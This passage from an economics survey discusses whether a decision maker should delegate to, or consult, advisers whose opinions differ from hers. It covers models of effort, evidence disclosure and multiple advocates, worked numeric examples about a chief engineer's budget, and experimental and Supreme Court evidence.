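If the adviser decides, he controls how the evidence is used. His expected loss after a signal is then σ̃² instead of σ̃² + B², so a signal is worth B² more to him.

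Letting the adviser decide also gives him less reason to look for a signal. If he finds nothing, he no longer has to accept her choice of 0, so his expected loss falls from σ₀² + μ² to σ₀². A signal is therefore worth μ² less to him.

Since B is smaller than μ, complacency always outweighs the gain from control. The adviser's incentive to search falls by μ² − B², which is exactly the persuasion motive, and he now works no harder than a like-minded adviser.

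In the example with μ = 1, giving the adviser authority adds 0.25 to his gain from a signal and subtracts 1, so the gain drops from 1.25 to 0.5. His chance of finding a signal falls from 33% to 18%. The chief engineer's expected loss rises from 0.83 to 1.77, which is worse than the 1.00 she would expect with no adviser. The adviser would still be glad to take over because, by his own prior, his expected loss, including his effort, would fall from 1.75 to 0.95.

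### When both of them can search

To compare their model with Aghion and Tirole's, Che and Kartik let the decision maker search as well. She and the adviser search at the same time, and both see any signal that either finds. The table uses μ = 1 and gives both the same cost of effort.

| | She decides | He decides |
|---|---|---|
| His gain from a signal | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Her gain from a signal | 0.50 | 1.25 |
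| His chance of finding one | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Her chance of finding one | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Her expected loss, counting her effort | 0.82 | 1.63 |

When the colleague decides, the chief engineer has to persuade him, and the two swap workloads. The chance that at least one of them finds a signal stays at 40%, but only because searching takes the same effort for both. If only the colleague has the time and the test rig, less of the work gets done when it moves to the chief engineer.

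Che and Kartik show in their sixth proposition that, however large the difference of opinion, delegation lowers the adviser's effort and raises the decision maker's, and that she is strictly better off keeping the decision. They assume that she delegates the decision completely or not at all, and that effort becomes burdensome quickly enough that there is only one equilibrium.

The effect on effort depends on the disagreement being one of opinion. A colleague who shares her prior but has a stake of b = 0.5 expects her action to be 0.5 too low whether or not there is a signal. Authority therefore reduces his loss by 0.25 in both cases, so the gain from control and the complacency cancel, and he searches as hard as before. She should still keep the decision, because his stake would add 0.25 to her loss every time he used his authority.

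### When authority does raise effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model, both sides prefer to adopt no project if neither of them learns anything. Who has authority therefore makes no difference when there is no information, so having authority cannot make the adviser complacent.

The engineers' firm could imitate this with a rule that the budget stays evenly split unless someone has a test result. Giving the colleague authority would then affect only what he does with a result. His gain from finding one rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and his chance of finding one rises from 33% to 37%. The chief engineer's expected loss is 0.91, far below the 1.77 she faces if he has full authority, but still above the 0.83 she faces if she decides herself. Authority makes him try harder here, but it would have to raise his effort much more to make up for the control she loses.

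Che and Kartik accept that authority affects how hard people look for information, but they reject the conclusion that having it always makes an adviser look harder. They argue that in many situations who is in charge matters even when there is no new information, and sometimes especially then.

### When only the adviser sees the result

Giving the adviser authority to decide demotivates him even more when his search is private, because an adviser who decides for himself also has no prejudice to avoid. In the example, his gain from a signal falls from 1.47 to 0.5.

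But private search also weakens the case for keeping the decision. An adviser who chooses which signals to show already has some influence over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole call this influence *real* authority, as opposed to the formal right to decide. Che and Kartik therefore cannot say in general whether the decision maker should delegate to an adviser whose opinion she has to take as given. In the running example she should not, since her loss is 0.86 if she decides and 1.77 if he does.

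The answer is definite when the decision-maker can also choose her adviser. If she delegates, she should pick someone like-minded, because having authority removes any extra effort a dissenter would have made. With a like-minded adviser, it makes no difference who decides. If she keeps the decision, a mild dissenter serves her better than someone like-minded. Keeping the decision and choosing a mild dissenter is therefore better than any form of complete delegation, which is the paper's seventh proposition. This result requires a pool of advisers that includes both like-minded people and mild dissenters.

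Dessein (2002) gives a reason to delegate that does not involve effort. In his model, the adviser already knows the state and can only make claims that nobody can check. Che and Kartik report his finding that delegation is best in this model whenever the conflict of interest is small enough.

Suppose the right tilt of the budget is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The colleague knows it exactly but wants 0.1 more. If the chief engineer believed whatever number he named, he would exaggerate. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the right tilt is above or below 0.3, and she responds with 0.65 or 0.15. When the right tilt is 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so he has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 it is on. Her expected loss is 0.031. If she let him decide, it would be 0.01.

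The chief engineer gains by delegating here because much of what her colleague knows is lost when he reports it. If he had hard evidence, and she knew he had it, he would reveal everything, and she would lose nothing by deciding for herself. Dessein's argument therefore applies most clearly when the adviser is already informed and his knowledge is a matter of judgement.

### Delegating to someone less sure

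Ilinov and colleagues argue for letting someone who disagrees make the decision. In their example, the president is 80% sure that the first of two policies is right, and learning the truth has a cost of 0.3. An expert who shares her belief adopts the first policy at once, while an undecided expert investigates and then adopts the right policy. In her view, choosing the undecided expert raises the chance of a right decision from 80% to 100%. She gives up no control, because they agree once he knows the truth.

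Letting the expert decide becomes a problem when he can stop short of certainty. In the full model, he can design any study he likes, and his effort is proportional to how much he expects the study to reduce his uncertainty. Ilinov and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest for someone who finds every possibility equally likely. The figures in the table are for a case where an undecided expert would need effort worth 0.63 to become certain.

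| Expert's belief in the first policy | His effort | Chance he is right if the first policy is right | Chance he is right if the second is right | President's estimate of a right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.07 | 38% | 94% | 48.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 75% | 75% | 75.0% |
| 0.67 | 0.07 | 94% | 38% | 82.5% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

With this cost, an expert who investigates does just enough to be 75% sure of whichever policy he adopts. An expert who starts out 80% sure is already past that point, so he doesn't investigate. The undecided expert investigates most, but the president would do better to adopt the first policy without him. He guards equally against both mistakes, while she thinks the first policy is four times as likely to be the right one and cares more about not rejecting it by mistake.

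If m is the president's belief in the first policy, the belief of the best expert is

√m / (√m + √(1 − m))

At m = 0.8 the formula gives two thirds, so her odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. The formula does not depend on how hard evidence is to obtain. If evidence became somewhat harder to obtain, the expert at two thirds would stop investigating. An undecided expert would still investigate a little, but the president would still be better off without that expert.

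In the 2025 revision of the paper, Ilinov and colleagues call the expert's behaviour *confirmatory learning*. He mainly studies the option he already favours, so he seldom ends up choosing another. When the second policy is right, the expert at two thirds recognises this only 38% of the time. Hiring someone less sure reduces this habit, and Ilinov and colleagues find that a small step in that direction does more good than harm even when the president has a strong leaning herself. In the example, though, a very small step does nothing, because an expert at 78% would not investigate either.

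With more than two options, the best expert also considers at least as many as a like-minded expert would. Suppose the president's odds on three policies are 16 to 4 to 1. At the same cost of evidence, an expert with her beliefs would adopt the first without investigating. The best expert, whose odds are 4 to 2 to 1, investigates the first two and never adopts the third.

All this holds if the expert only recommends a policy. When the expert at two thirds recommends the second policy, the president's belief in it rises from 20% to 60%, so she takes his advice. She would not take the same advice from the undecided expert in the table, because it would raise her belief only to 43%.

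### Why the two models disagree

Che and Kartik's advisers differ in their best guess about the state but are all equally unsure. When they make the decision themselves, they gain equally from a signal and search equally hard, so a dissenter's different guess only does harm. In the president's choice between two policies, however, an expert whose belief differs from hers must also be more or less sure than she is, unless he is exactly as confident in one policy as she is in the other. An expert who is less sure has more to learn for himself, and he still has that reason to search when he makes the decision.

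The engineers' model illustrates this difference. Suppose a second colleague has the same best guess as the chief engineer, 0, but is less sure of it, with a prior variance of 2 to her 1. If he decides, his gain from a signal is 1.33 and he finds one 35% of the time. He gives the signal a weight of two thirds, which she considers too much, but her expected loss is 0.85, compared with 0.91 with a like-minded adviser. If she keeps the decision, his gain is 1.25, he finds a signal 33% of the time, and her expected loss is slightly lower, at 0.83.

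A colleague who leans the same way as the decision maker but is less certain works harder when given authority, as Aghion and Tirole predicted, because the two would choose the same action without evidence. But who decides makes little difference, and most of the benefit comes from hiring someone less certain. A decision maker considering whether to delegate should therefore ask whether a candidate disagrees about the answer or is only less certain of it.

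### More evidence or different evidence

Ilinov and colleagues conjecture that a dissenter who could shape his evidence freely would gather different evidence rather than more of it. They do not work this out, but their example can be extended to test it.

Suppose the president keeps the decision and can see both how the expert designed his study and what it found. The expert puts only a one-third chance on the first policy. If he had authority to decide, he would spend effort worth 0.07. Without it, he has to lower her belief in the first policy from 80% to 50% to get the second adopted. He therefore looks for more evidence, spending effort worth 0.19, almost three times as much.

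He also looks for different evidence. His best study is one that, when it favours the second policy, makes her exactly indifferent between the two policies (assuming that she then follows him). Since she is indifferent, she gains nothing by switching. She still puts the chance of a right decision at 80%, as she would without him. The objection is therefore half right in this case. The dissenter works harder, but he designs his study so that she gets no benefit from it.

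The result changes if the president can split a budget between the two policies in any proportion. Suppose she gives each policy a share equal to her belief in it, and she and the expert each lose the squared difference between the first policy's share and the right share, which is 1 or 0. Evidence costs the same as before. An expert who shares her belief would not investigate, and the president's expected loss would stay at 0.16. The dissenter at one third would design a study that moves the president's belief in the first policy down to 25% or up to 91%, and her expected loss would fall to about 0.10.

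She gains this time because a graded decision has no single threshold at which he can stop. Every shift in her belief changes the budget and, by her own estimate, improves it on average. If he controlled the budget, he would give the first policy a third of the money without investigating, and her expected loss would be 0.38. So in this example, Che and Kartik's dissenter still works harder and still helps when he can design his evidence, provided that the decision is finely graded, the decision maker keeps control of it, and she can see how he got his results. The objection is serious for yes-or-no decisions.

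### Forbidding the safe choice

Che and Kartik compare only full authority with none. A decision maker could also let the adviser decide but rule out some of his options. Ilinov and colleagues discuss a model by Szalay (2005) in which this can help even when they agree about everything except the adviser's effort. If the decision maker forbids the safe choice that the adviser would make without information, he has to find out which of the riskier choices is right.

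Suppose the chief engineer delegates to a like-minded colleague, and that a test always gives a result but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.6. Knowing the result would reduce his loss by only 0.5, so he doesn't run the test, chooses a tilt of 0 and leaves her with a loss of 1.00. Now suppose she forbids every tilt between −0.5 and 0.5. Leaving aside the effort, his loss would be 1.25 without a result and 0.55 on average with one. The test now reduces his loss by 0.70, so he runs it. Her loss falls to 0.55, even though the rule sometimes forces him to tilt the budget further than the evidence supports.

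The rule is much less attractive when a search can fail. With the usual cost of effort in the running example, it would raise his chance of finding a signal from 18% to 23%. But in the 77% of cases where he found nothing, he would have to tilt the budget without knowing which way, and her loss would rise from 0.91 to 1.09.

Such a rule can mean a smaller loss for the decision maker when the adviser's preferences differ from hers. According to Ilinov and colleagues, Ball and Gao find that she may benefit from some difference. Without information, the adviser would then make a different choice from hers, so she gives up less by forbidding his choice. For example, a colleague with a stake of b = 0.5 would choose 0.5 if he knew nothing. If the chief engineer forbids everything from just above 0 to just above 1, his best remaining choice is 0, which is what she wants when there is no evidence.

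In Ilinov and colleagues' model, the president gains nothing by banning an option, because the option an uninformed expert would choose is also the one most likely to be right. Banning the first policy would prevent its adoption in the 80% of cases where she expects it to be best. Ilinov and colleagues prove that, with payoffs of this kind, leaving every option open is always at least as good as restricting the choice. Senkov, a co-author, includes a later version of the work in his dissertation and concludes that choosing an expert with the right beliefs works better than restricting what the expert may do.

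Bans are also hard to keep to. If a like-minded colleague reported no evidence, he and the chief engineer would both want to choose 0, so she would be tempted to waive her rule. If he expected her to waive it, the ban would give him no extra reason to run the test. Che and Kartik point out that the prejudice effect motivates an adviser without any such commitment. When a dissenter reports no evidence, the decision maker moves away from his opinion because that is her best choice at the time, so he has no reason to expect her to relent.

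## Several advisers with different opinions

If a colleague believes in the first technology and hides some of the evidence against it, the chief engineer could also ask someone who believes in the second. Each would have the dissenter's extra reason to search for evidence, and each might show her what the other hides. Courts, legislatures and regulators often hear from opposing sides for similar reasons.

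### Why two advocates can find more than one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the best-known argument for opposed advisers, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates its model. In the model, a decision maker can tilt towards either of two options or keep the status quo. There may be evidence for either option, and if she sees evidence for both, or for neither, the status quo is best. She cannot write a contract that depends on advisers' effort or evidence, so she can pay them only according to the decision she makes.

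This makes it hard to motivate one person to investigate both sides. Once he has found evidence for one option, evidence for the other would cancel it, and the status quo would remain as if he had done nothing.

Suppose that investigating either option takes effort worth K and yields evidence 30% of the time. To get a single investigator to look into both, the decision maker has to pay him about 8.3K whenever she abandons the status quo. That averages 3.5K for effort worth 2K. If she hires an advocate for each option, she can pay each about 4.8K when she chooses his option. She chooses each option 21% of the time, so she pays 2K in total on average, exactly what the advocates' effort is worth. If each investigation succeeded at least half the time, no payment of this kind would persuade a single person to do both, because the second investigation would not make her more likely to abandon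 the status quo.

These advocates need not believe in their causes, because they are paid to support one side. In Beniers and colleagues' version, they also cannot hide what they find. The argument is therefore about how to divide and reward work, and it does not apply directly to unpaid advisers who already disagree. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that advisers who already favour a side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they are hired as advocates.

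### Whether one side reveals what the other hides

Opposed advisers may also leave less evidence hidden. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Milgrom and Roberts about a naive decision maker who learns only what people show her and draws no conclusions from silence. Rival parties help her because each piece of evidence is likely to suit one of them, and that party will show it to her.

The chief engineer draws conclusions from silence. Suppose someone has already run a test and left the log in a large archive. Two colleagues search for it separately, under the usual assumptions about effort, and neither knows whether the other has found it. One has the opinion μ = 1 and the other μ = −1. When both are silent, her suspicions of the two cancel out and her estimate stays at 0. The first colleague therefore hides results between −2 and 0, and the second hides results between 0 and 2. Every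 result suits at least one of them, so if both find the log, she is certain to see it.

The table compares this pair with other advisers she could ask, all searching in private.

| Advisers | Chance that each finds the log | Chance that she sees it | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dissenter (μ = 1) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Two like-minded advisers | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Two dissenters on the same side (μ = 1) | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
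| Two opposed dissenters (μ = 1 and μ = −1) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The second dissenter helps her, but she gains almost nothing from choosing one on the opposite side, because both opposed colleagues find the log only 9% of the time. In the 42% of cases where just one of them finds it, nobody can expose him if he hides it.

He is also a little more willing to hide it than he would be alone. She estimates that a single dissenter hides about 39% of what he finds, and that each of the opposed pair hides about 42%. Silence is safer for both because she no longer holds it against either side. Kartik and colleagues prove a similar result in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* for advisers who want to push her belief in opposite directions. If they might hold the same piece of evidence, and neither showing nor hiding it costs them anything, each discloses strictly less than he would alone. Some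 decision makers would then do better with either adviser alone than with both.

Opposing biases matter more when nobody can check the advisers' opinions. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) study two perfectly informed experts with known biases. The decision maker always gains by consulting both if their biases lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. Even with opposing biases, she does not learn everything the experts know. But Krishna and Morgan also find that consulting only extremists is worthless to her.

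### Why each expert searches less when others search

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study how hard such advisers work to obtain evidence. They find that each adviser searches less when the others search more, whether the others are allies or opponents. One might expect an adviser with an opponent to search more, since he needs more evidence to counter the other side.

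A yes-or-no example shows why. Everyone initially thinks the first technology has a 50% chance of being better, and the decision maker gives it a share of the budget equal to the probability she assigns to its being better. An expert wants that share to be as large as possible, whether or not the technology is better. The decision maker expects him to find a result half the time, and his results are right 80% of the time. He shows favourable results and hides unfavourable ones.

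If he is her only adviser, his silence lowers her belief to 0.40, while a favourable result raises it to 0.80. So he gains 0.40 from a favourable result.

Now an opponent searches equally hard for evidence in favour of the second technology. If the first expert shows a favourable result, he and the decision maker both hold a belief of 0.80. Because they agree, he expects the opponent's report to leave her belief unchanged on average, so showing the result is worth as much to him as before.

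The opponent changes how much the expert loses by failing to find that result. Before the opponent reports, her belief would be 0.40, although the evidence the expert missed supports 0.80. Because she would be too pessimistic, the opponent's report would tend to raise her belief. He would often have nothing to show, and she would take his silence as a good sign for the first technology. Averaged over what he might report, her belief would be about 0.44. The favourable result is now worth only 0.36 to the expert, so he has less reason to look for it. Replacing the opponent with an ally would reduce its value slightly more, to 0.35.

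The decision maker therefore has to choose between more experts and better-informed ones. Suppose an expert pays 0.19 times the probability of finding a result, and cannot raise that probability above one half. Half of all results are favourable, so finding a result is worth 0.20 to him if he works alone, and he searches as hard as he can, provided the decision maker expects him to. If an opponent searches equally hard, finding a result is worth only 0.18 to him, so they will not both search. At best, one of them searches as hard as he can while the other does nothing. If the decision maker expects equal effort from both, neither searches, and she would do better with one expert.

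The effect can reverse when search takes time. *Dynamic Expert Incentives* (Wong and Yang, 2018) models two experts with the same bias who search continuously and immediately see what the other finds. If search takes both the same effort, each relies on the other and searches less. If one can search with less effort, his presence may lead the other to start searching. The longer this expert goes without producing evidence, the more the decision maker suspects that he is hiding something. When he has found nothing, both experts know that she has become too pessimistic, and the second searches to correct her. This is the prejudice effect, except that suspicion of one expert motivates the other.

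### When advisers affect each other's disclosures

A rival can change what advisers show even if they already have their evidence. In the 2026 paper, Kartik and colleagues study advisers with separate pieces of evidence, such as the results of different tests. Each adviser's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the decision maker's belief.

When neither showing nor hiding evidence costs anything, each adviser shows exactly what he would show if he were alone. This is because an adviser whose result is just good enough to show would leave the decision maker with the same belief whether he showed it or stayed silent, and he holds that belief himself. Since they agree, he has no reason to expect another adviser's evidence to move her belief up or down.

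When advisers are penalised for hiding evidence, each discloses more if the others disclose more. Suppose an adviser holds unfavourable evidence that puts the probability at 0.10, while silence would leave the person he advises at 0.25. If the penalty for hiding is 0.15, he is indifferent between showing the evidence and hiding it. Now suppose she will also see an independent test that is right 75% of the time. People expect evidence to move others towards their own view, so he expects the test to lower her belief after silence, to about 0.22 on average. Hiding now gains him only 0.12, which is less than the penalty, so he shows the evidence.

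Rivals have the opposite effect when showing evidence has a downside for the adviser, such as paying lawyers to prepare documents or revealing a trade secret. He then shows his result only if it is clearly better than what the decision maker would believe without it. If he withholds such a result, she will be too pessimistic, but he expects the other advisers' evidence to correct this, which makes silence more attractive.

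Kartik and colleagues give an example in which this harms the decision maker. Each adviser has an 80% chance of obtaining a result. Three results in ten are conclusive, and the others are right 70% of the time. Showing a result lowers an adviser's payoff by 0.36. An adviser working alone shows all his favourable results, because even an inconclusive one raises the decision maker's belief from 0.31 to 0.70. If an opponent may also produce conclusive proof, showing an inconclusive result gains him only 0.359 on average, which is less than the 0.36 he loses by showing it. Each adviser then shows only conclusive results, and the decision maker's expected loss is 0.190, compared with 0.186 when she hears from one adviser.

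Lowering the cost of disclosure does not necessarily help her. In the same example, raising the cost to 0.38 allows an equilibrium in which one adviser shows nothing, even if he has proof. The other adviser again shows his weaker results, and her loss returns to 0.186.

### What this implies for penalties on hiding

Penalties for hiding evidence work well with several advisers, because a penalty makes each adviser disclose more, which strengthens the others' reasons to disclose. With such a penalty, adding an adviser always helps the decision maker. Kartik and colleagues mention the American prosecutor's duty to hand over evidence that favours the defence, financial advisers' duties to their clients, and the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

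But in this model, advisers receive their evidence without working for it. In Xu and Suen's model, an adviser also has less incentive to hide evidence when someone else can obtain independent information, but a penalty still makes advisers search less. Penalties are therefore safest when advisers come across evidence in their ordinary work.

Advisers who disagree about the facts would keep most of their motivation to search even if they had to reveal what they found. If the chief engineer could force the two opposed colleagues to show her the log whenever they found it, each would find it 28% of the time instead of 30%. She would see it 48% of the time instead of 33%, and her expected loss would fall from 0.79 to 0.76.

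### Which conclusions carry over to differences of opinion

Both papers by Kartik, Lee and Suen assume that everyone has the same prior and that advisers want to move the decision maker's belief in a fixed direction, whatever the truth. Neither assumption fits the engineers, so the conclusions need checking in their case.

The effect of disagreement on effort carries over to several advisers. Suppose each of two dissenters runs his own independent test, with σ₀² = σ₁² = 1 as before, and everyone sees the results. If the other dissenter finds nothing, a signal is worth 1.25 to an adviser with μ = 1. If the other finds a signal, his own is worth only 0.31, because the other signal has removed much of the uncertainty and moved the decision maker closer to what he wants. Each therefore finds a signal 29% of the time, rather than the 33% he would alone. These figures are the same whether the two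 disagree with her in the same direction or in opposite directions, because a signal closes the same share of the gap either way.

Her expected loss still falls from 0.83 with one dissenter to 0.74 with two, about the same as with a single adviser at μ = 2. With a different cost of effort, though, adding an adviser could make her much worse off. Suppose effort costs 1.2 times the probability of success, which cannot exceed 90%. One dissenter working alone would search hard enough to reach 90%, and her loss would be 0.55. If two dissenters each expected the other to do an equal share, each would find a signal only about 5% of the time, and her loss would be 0.95.

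The finding that rivals have no effect when disclosure and hiding are free does not carry over exactly, because it depends on payoffs that rise linearly with the chief engineer's belief. Suppose she takes silence at face value and is sure to see a second, independent test. A colleague with μ = 1 would then hide signals between about −2.05 and 0.05, instead of between −2 and 0. He hides slightly more because her action will be closer to what he wants even if he stays silent. The change is small here, but the theorem does not guarantee that it always will be.

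A leader also has to weigh an adviser's independence against his other qualities. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) describes a leader who can consult either or both of two advisers. One shares most of her views but has information that is imprecise or largely known to her already, while the other is more biased but has more precise or independent information.

### Teams and committees whose members disagree

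Economists have written less about groups whose members hold different priors. In *The Disagreement Dividend*, Bonomi (2023) studies teams that produce things rather than give advice. Two colleagues have two periods to work on a project, and each benefits from the other's successes as well as their own. An optimist thinks that effort can produce a breakthrough, while a sceptic thinks the project is a waste of time. If there is a breakthrough in the first period, the sceptic learns that she was wrong and starts to work.

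The optimist therefore works harder beside a sceptic than beside another optimist, for much the same reason as Che and Kartik's dissenter. Suppose an optimist normally has a 40% chance of a breakthrough in each period, and values a colleague's breakthrough as much as her own. With a sceptic, she raises her chance in the first period to 56%. If the project is promising, the mixed pair can expect 1.18 breakthroughs over the two periods, while a pair of optimists can expect 1.6 because both work from the start. The mixed pair would expect more breakthroughs than the optimists only if each adviser valued the other's success nearly three times as much as their own.

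The comparison changes if a manager has two optimists and two sceptics to place. Two mixed teams can expect 2.37 breakthroughs in total, while putting the optimists together yields 1.6 and leaves the sceptics idle. Bonomi also considers a case with two promising approaches and two people, each of whom believes in one approach and doubts the other. Both then work harder because each hopes to convert the other. In the model with one approach, a sceptic may instead work less beside an optimist to avoid discouraging her. These results require that people gain from each other's success, because rivals who would gain from each other's mistakes have no reason to correct them.

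Habermacher and Riquelme, in *Diversity and Empowerment in Organizations*, study a manager who gathers information and a worker who carries out the project, when the two hold different beliefs. They find that larger differences in belief can improve both the choice of project and the work on it, but their model includes only these two people rather than several rival advisers.

Research on committees is mostly about differences in preferences. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee acquires more information. If the committee's designer can choose both the members and the rule, she requires unanimity and gives the decisive role to someone moderately biased towards one decision. The other members are extremists opposed to that person, and they supply information but can't settle the decision themselves.

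### Asking advisers one at a time

A decision maker can also consult her advisers in sequence, which affects whom she should choose. In *Information acquisition and voting with heterogeneous experts*, Tan and Wen (2020) study a planner who selects experts to gather costly signals before a vote between two options. They find that if she consults the experts one by one, she should pick extreme ones, each biased against the option that the pivotal voter currently prefers. If the experts all work at once, she should pick mildly biased ones. Consulting them in sequence is more flexible, but the best simultaneous panel can do better when information costs little. These experts also differ in preference, so it remains open whether experts with extreme priors would work as well.

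Beniers and colleagues give a reason, based on pay, for having advocates search one after the other. Suppose two advocates search at the same time over two periods, and one finds evidence in the first. The other can then only restore the status quo. To keep him working, the decision maker has to reward him for the status quo, which he might have obtained without doing anything. If she instead waits for the first advocate to finish, she can set the second one's reward according to what the first found, and avoid overpaying either of them. But the decision is then slower or the search less thorough. Governments often prepare budgets in sequence, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

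Kartik and colleagues find that when advisers speak in turn, and hiding information in itself makes an adviser worse off, the first adviser reveals more if the second is likely to be well informed. They cannot say in general whether the decision maker learns more by hearing advisers in turn or together.

Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, considers a decision maker, such as a patient choosing a surgeon, who already has some private information, asks experts for recommendations and hires one expert to carry out his own recommendation. All the experts want to be hired, and nobody can check whether they did any research. Shen finds that the decision maker should ask them one at a time, without saying what earlier experts recommended, and hire one as soon as the remaining experts could not change her mind. An expert who is asked then thinks he is probably early in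 the line and will get the job if he gives the right answer, so the research is worth doing.

This can fail when the experts think the decision maker trusts her own information too much. An expert then has a reason to guess what she already believes and recommend that, and in some cases no procedure extracts all the useful information, however easy it is to collect. She and the experts disagree about how good her information is, not about which answer is more likely to be right. Because the experts care only about being hired, they have no desire to persuade her that could offset the temptation to flatter her. Shen shows that consulting enough experts removes the problem, so a decision maker has more reason to consult many experts if they consider her overconfident.

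## What experiments and institutions show about disagreement and evidence

The case for a dissenting adviser assumes that he looks harder for evidence because he expects it to persuade the decision maker, that he hides some of what he finds, and that she takes this into account when he reports nothing. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions much better than others, and nobody seems to have tested them all in one experiment.

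### Do people expect evidence to persuade others?

In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested Kartik and colleagues' theorem about people with different priors. They recruited about 600 Americans online and asked each of them how likely twelve factual statements were to be true. One statement was that the United States spent more than 10% of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid, and another was that rhino horn consists of the same protein as human hair.

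About 200 of them then received hints that were right either 65% or 90% of the time, and revised their estimates. Another 200 later predicted the average revised estimate of a set of these participants who had started with the same estimate, say 20%. They knew that starting estimate and how accurate the hints were, but not the hints themselves. Accurate predictions improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

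A predictor who shares the others' starting belief should expect no change in it on average. These predictors expected almost none, with no significant change for the 65% hints and a rise of about 5 percentage points for the 90% hints. Predictors who started with a different belief expected the hints to move the others toward their own view, by about 12 points with the 65% hints and 17 with the 90% hints.

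So people expect evidence to persuade, as Che and Kartik's adviser does, but the accuracy of the evidence affected their expectations much less than Bayes' rule implies. Under that rule, someone who gives a statement an 80% chance of being true should expect people who start at 20% to reach 24% after the less accurate hints and 52% after the more accurate ones. In the experiment, accuracy clearly mattered only when the two beliefs were more than 40 points apart, and it made practically no difference for three politically charged statements.

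To find out why, Agranov and Detkova asked a third group to predict how a single participant had responded to a hint that the predictor could also see. They estimated how much weight people give to their starting belief and to the hint, where Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1. Participants revising their own beliefs gave the starting belief 0.55 and the hint 0.46. The predictors expected other people to give them only 0.31 and 0.43. Someone who gives both too little weight ends up near 50% whatever the hint, so better hints seem to make little difference.

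This drift towards 50% also complicates the main result. A predictor at 80% who thinks that people at 20% will drift towards the middle expects them to move closer to his own view even after a hint that contains no information. With the estimated weights, he would expect them to rise to 39% after such a hint.

The predictors who shared the others' belief show how large this drift might be. For people starting at 20%, the typical forecast in Agranov and Detkova's regressions was 25% using the median and 32% using the mean. They think the mean is less reliable, because errors near the end of the scale can go mostly in one direction. Drift probably still accounts for some of the 12 points, but it is unlikely to account for all of them, because the predictors' own beliefs help to explain their forecasts. When Agranov and Detkova used the predictor's belief to calculate how likely each hint was,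 they could account for 43% of the variation in forecasts, compared with 27% when they used the other people's belief.

They got the best overall fit from an equal mixture of the two, which suggests that predictors treated other people's opinions as information, unlike Che and Kartik's adviser. If the colleague with μ = 1 moved halfway towards the chief engineer's opinion when he learned it, his gain from persuasion would fall from 0.75 to 0.19. But the participants had only just learned what some strangers believed. Colleagues who still disagree after years of working together have presumably already learned what they can from each other's opinions.

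The experiment did not ask anyone to search for evidence. If advisers think as these participants did, they have a reason to find some evidence to show the decision maker, but little reason to find good evidence unless the disagreement is large.

### Does evidence bring people round?

The decision maker also has to respond to evidence roughly as the adviser expects. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) found that people learning political facts revised their beliefs by about 73% of the amount Bayes' rule requires. When the information agreed with their existing beliefs, he could not statistically distinguish their learning from perfect learning. They therefore fell short mainly when the information contradicted their beliefs, which is the kind a dissenter hopes to bring.

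A shortfall of this size would weaken the persuasion motive but not remove it. Suppose the chief engineer changes her opinion only 73% as much as she should after every signal, and her colleague knows this. With public search and μ = 1, his gain from a signal falls from 1.25 to 1.06, and his chance of finding one falls from 33% to 30%.

People seem to be less open to other people's opinions than to facts. Kappes (2020) brought participants to a laboratory in pairs and showed them how much another person had bet on a judgement, which indicated that person's confidence. Participants made less use of this information when the other person disagreed with them, possibly because they could easily dismiss an opinion as subjective. A dissenter may therefore gain little by sounding confident, and more by finding hard evidence.

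### Do people search harder when they disagree?

No laboratory experiment seems to have tested Che and Kartik's central claim, that an adviser works harder when his opinion is further from the decision maker's. The closest experiments concern opposed interests or group decisions.

In *Information gatekeepers*, two adversaries can pay for public information to influence a decision maker. The theory predicts that if information becomes more expensive for one of them, that one will collect less and the other more. Participants in the laboratory behaved much as predicted. They made mistakes in about 15% of their decisions and were more prone to collect too much information (39%) than too little (8%). These two rates are presumably shares of the decisions in which each mistake was possible.

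People will therefore pay for evidence that might sway someone else, and may even spend too much on it. The experiment also supports the prediction that an adviser searches more when a rival searches less. But these rivals wanted different decisions, so their behaviour does not show how a difference of opinion would affect people who want the same decision.

Firm opinions may also discourage search. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* describes two experiments on collective decisions in which participants consistently acquired less information than theory predicted. The suggested reason in one of them, by Elbittar and colleagues, is that participants had biased priors. A voter who feels sure of the answer sees little point in paying to check it. This is consistent with Che and Kartik, whose advisers are all equally unsure and differ only in their best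 guess. But an employer who recruits people with strong opinions may get people who think they have nothing left to learn.

### Longer opinions at the Supreme Court

Che and Kartik offer one piece of evidence from the US Supreme Court. They treat the justices as advisers who write opinions to persuade lower courts, future courts and the public. If the justices disagree, their audience is probably divided too, so they have more reason to work at persuading it. Che and Kartik say a simple regression supports this, because the majority's opinion tends to be longer when more justices dissent. They do not report the sample, the size of the effect or the controls, and say only that the details are available from them.

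For *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner counted the words in 446 majority opinions from the court's 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms. Their table groups the majority opinions by the number of dissenting opinions, which can be smaller than the number of dissenting justices.

| Average words in the majority opinion | No dissenting opinion | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 446 cases | 3,362 | 4,006 | 5,146 |
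| 335 signed opinions in orally argued cases | 4,308 | 5,041 | 6,177 |

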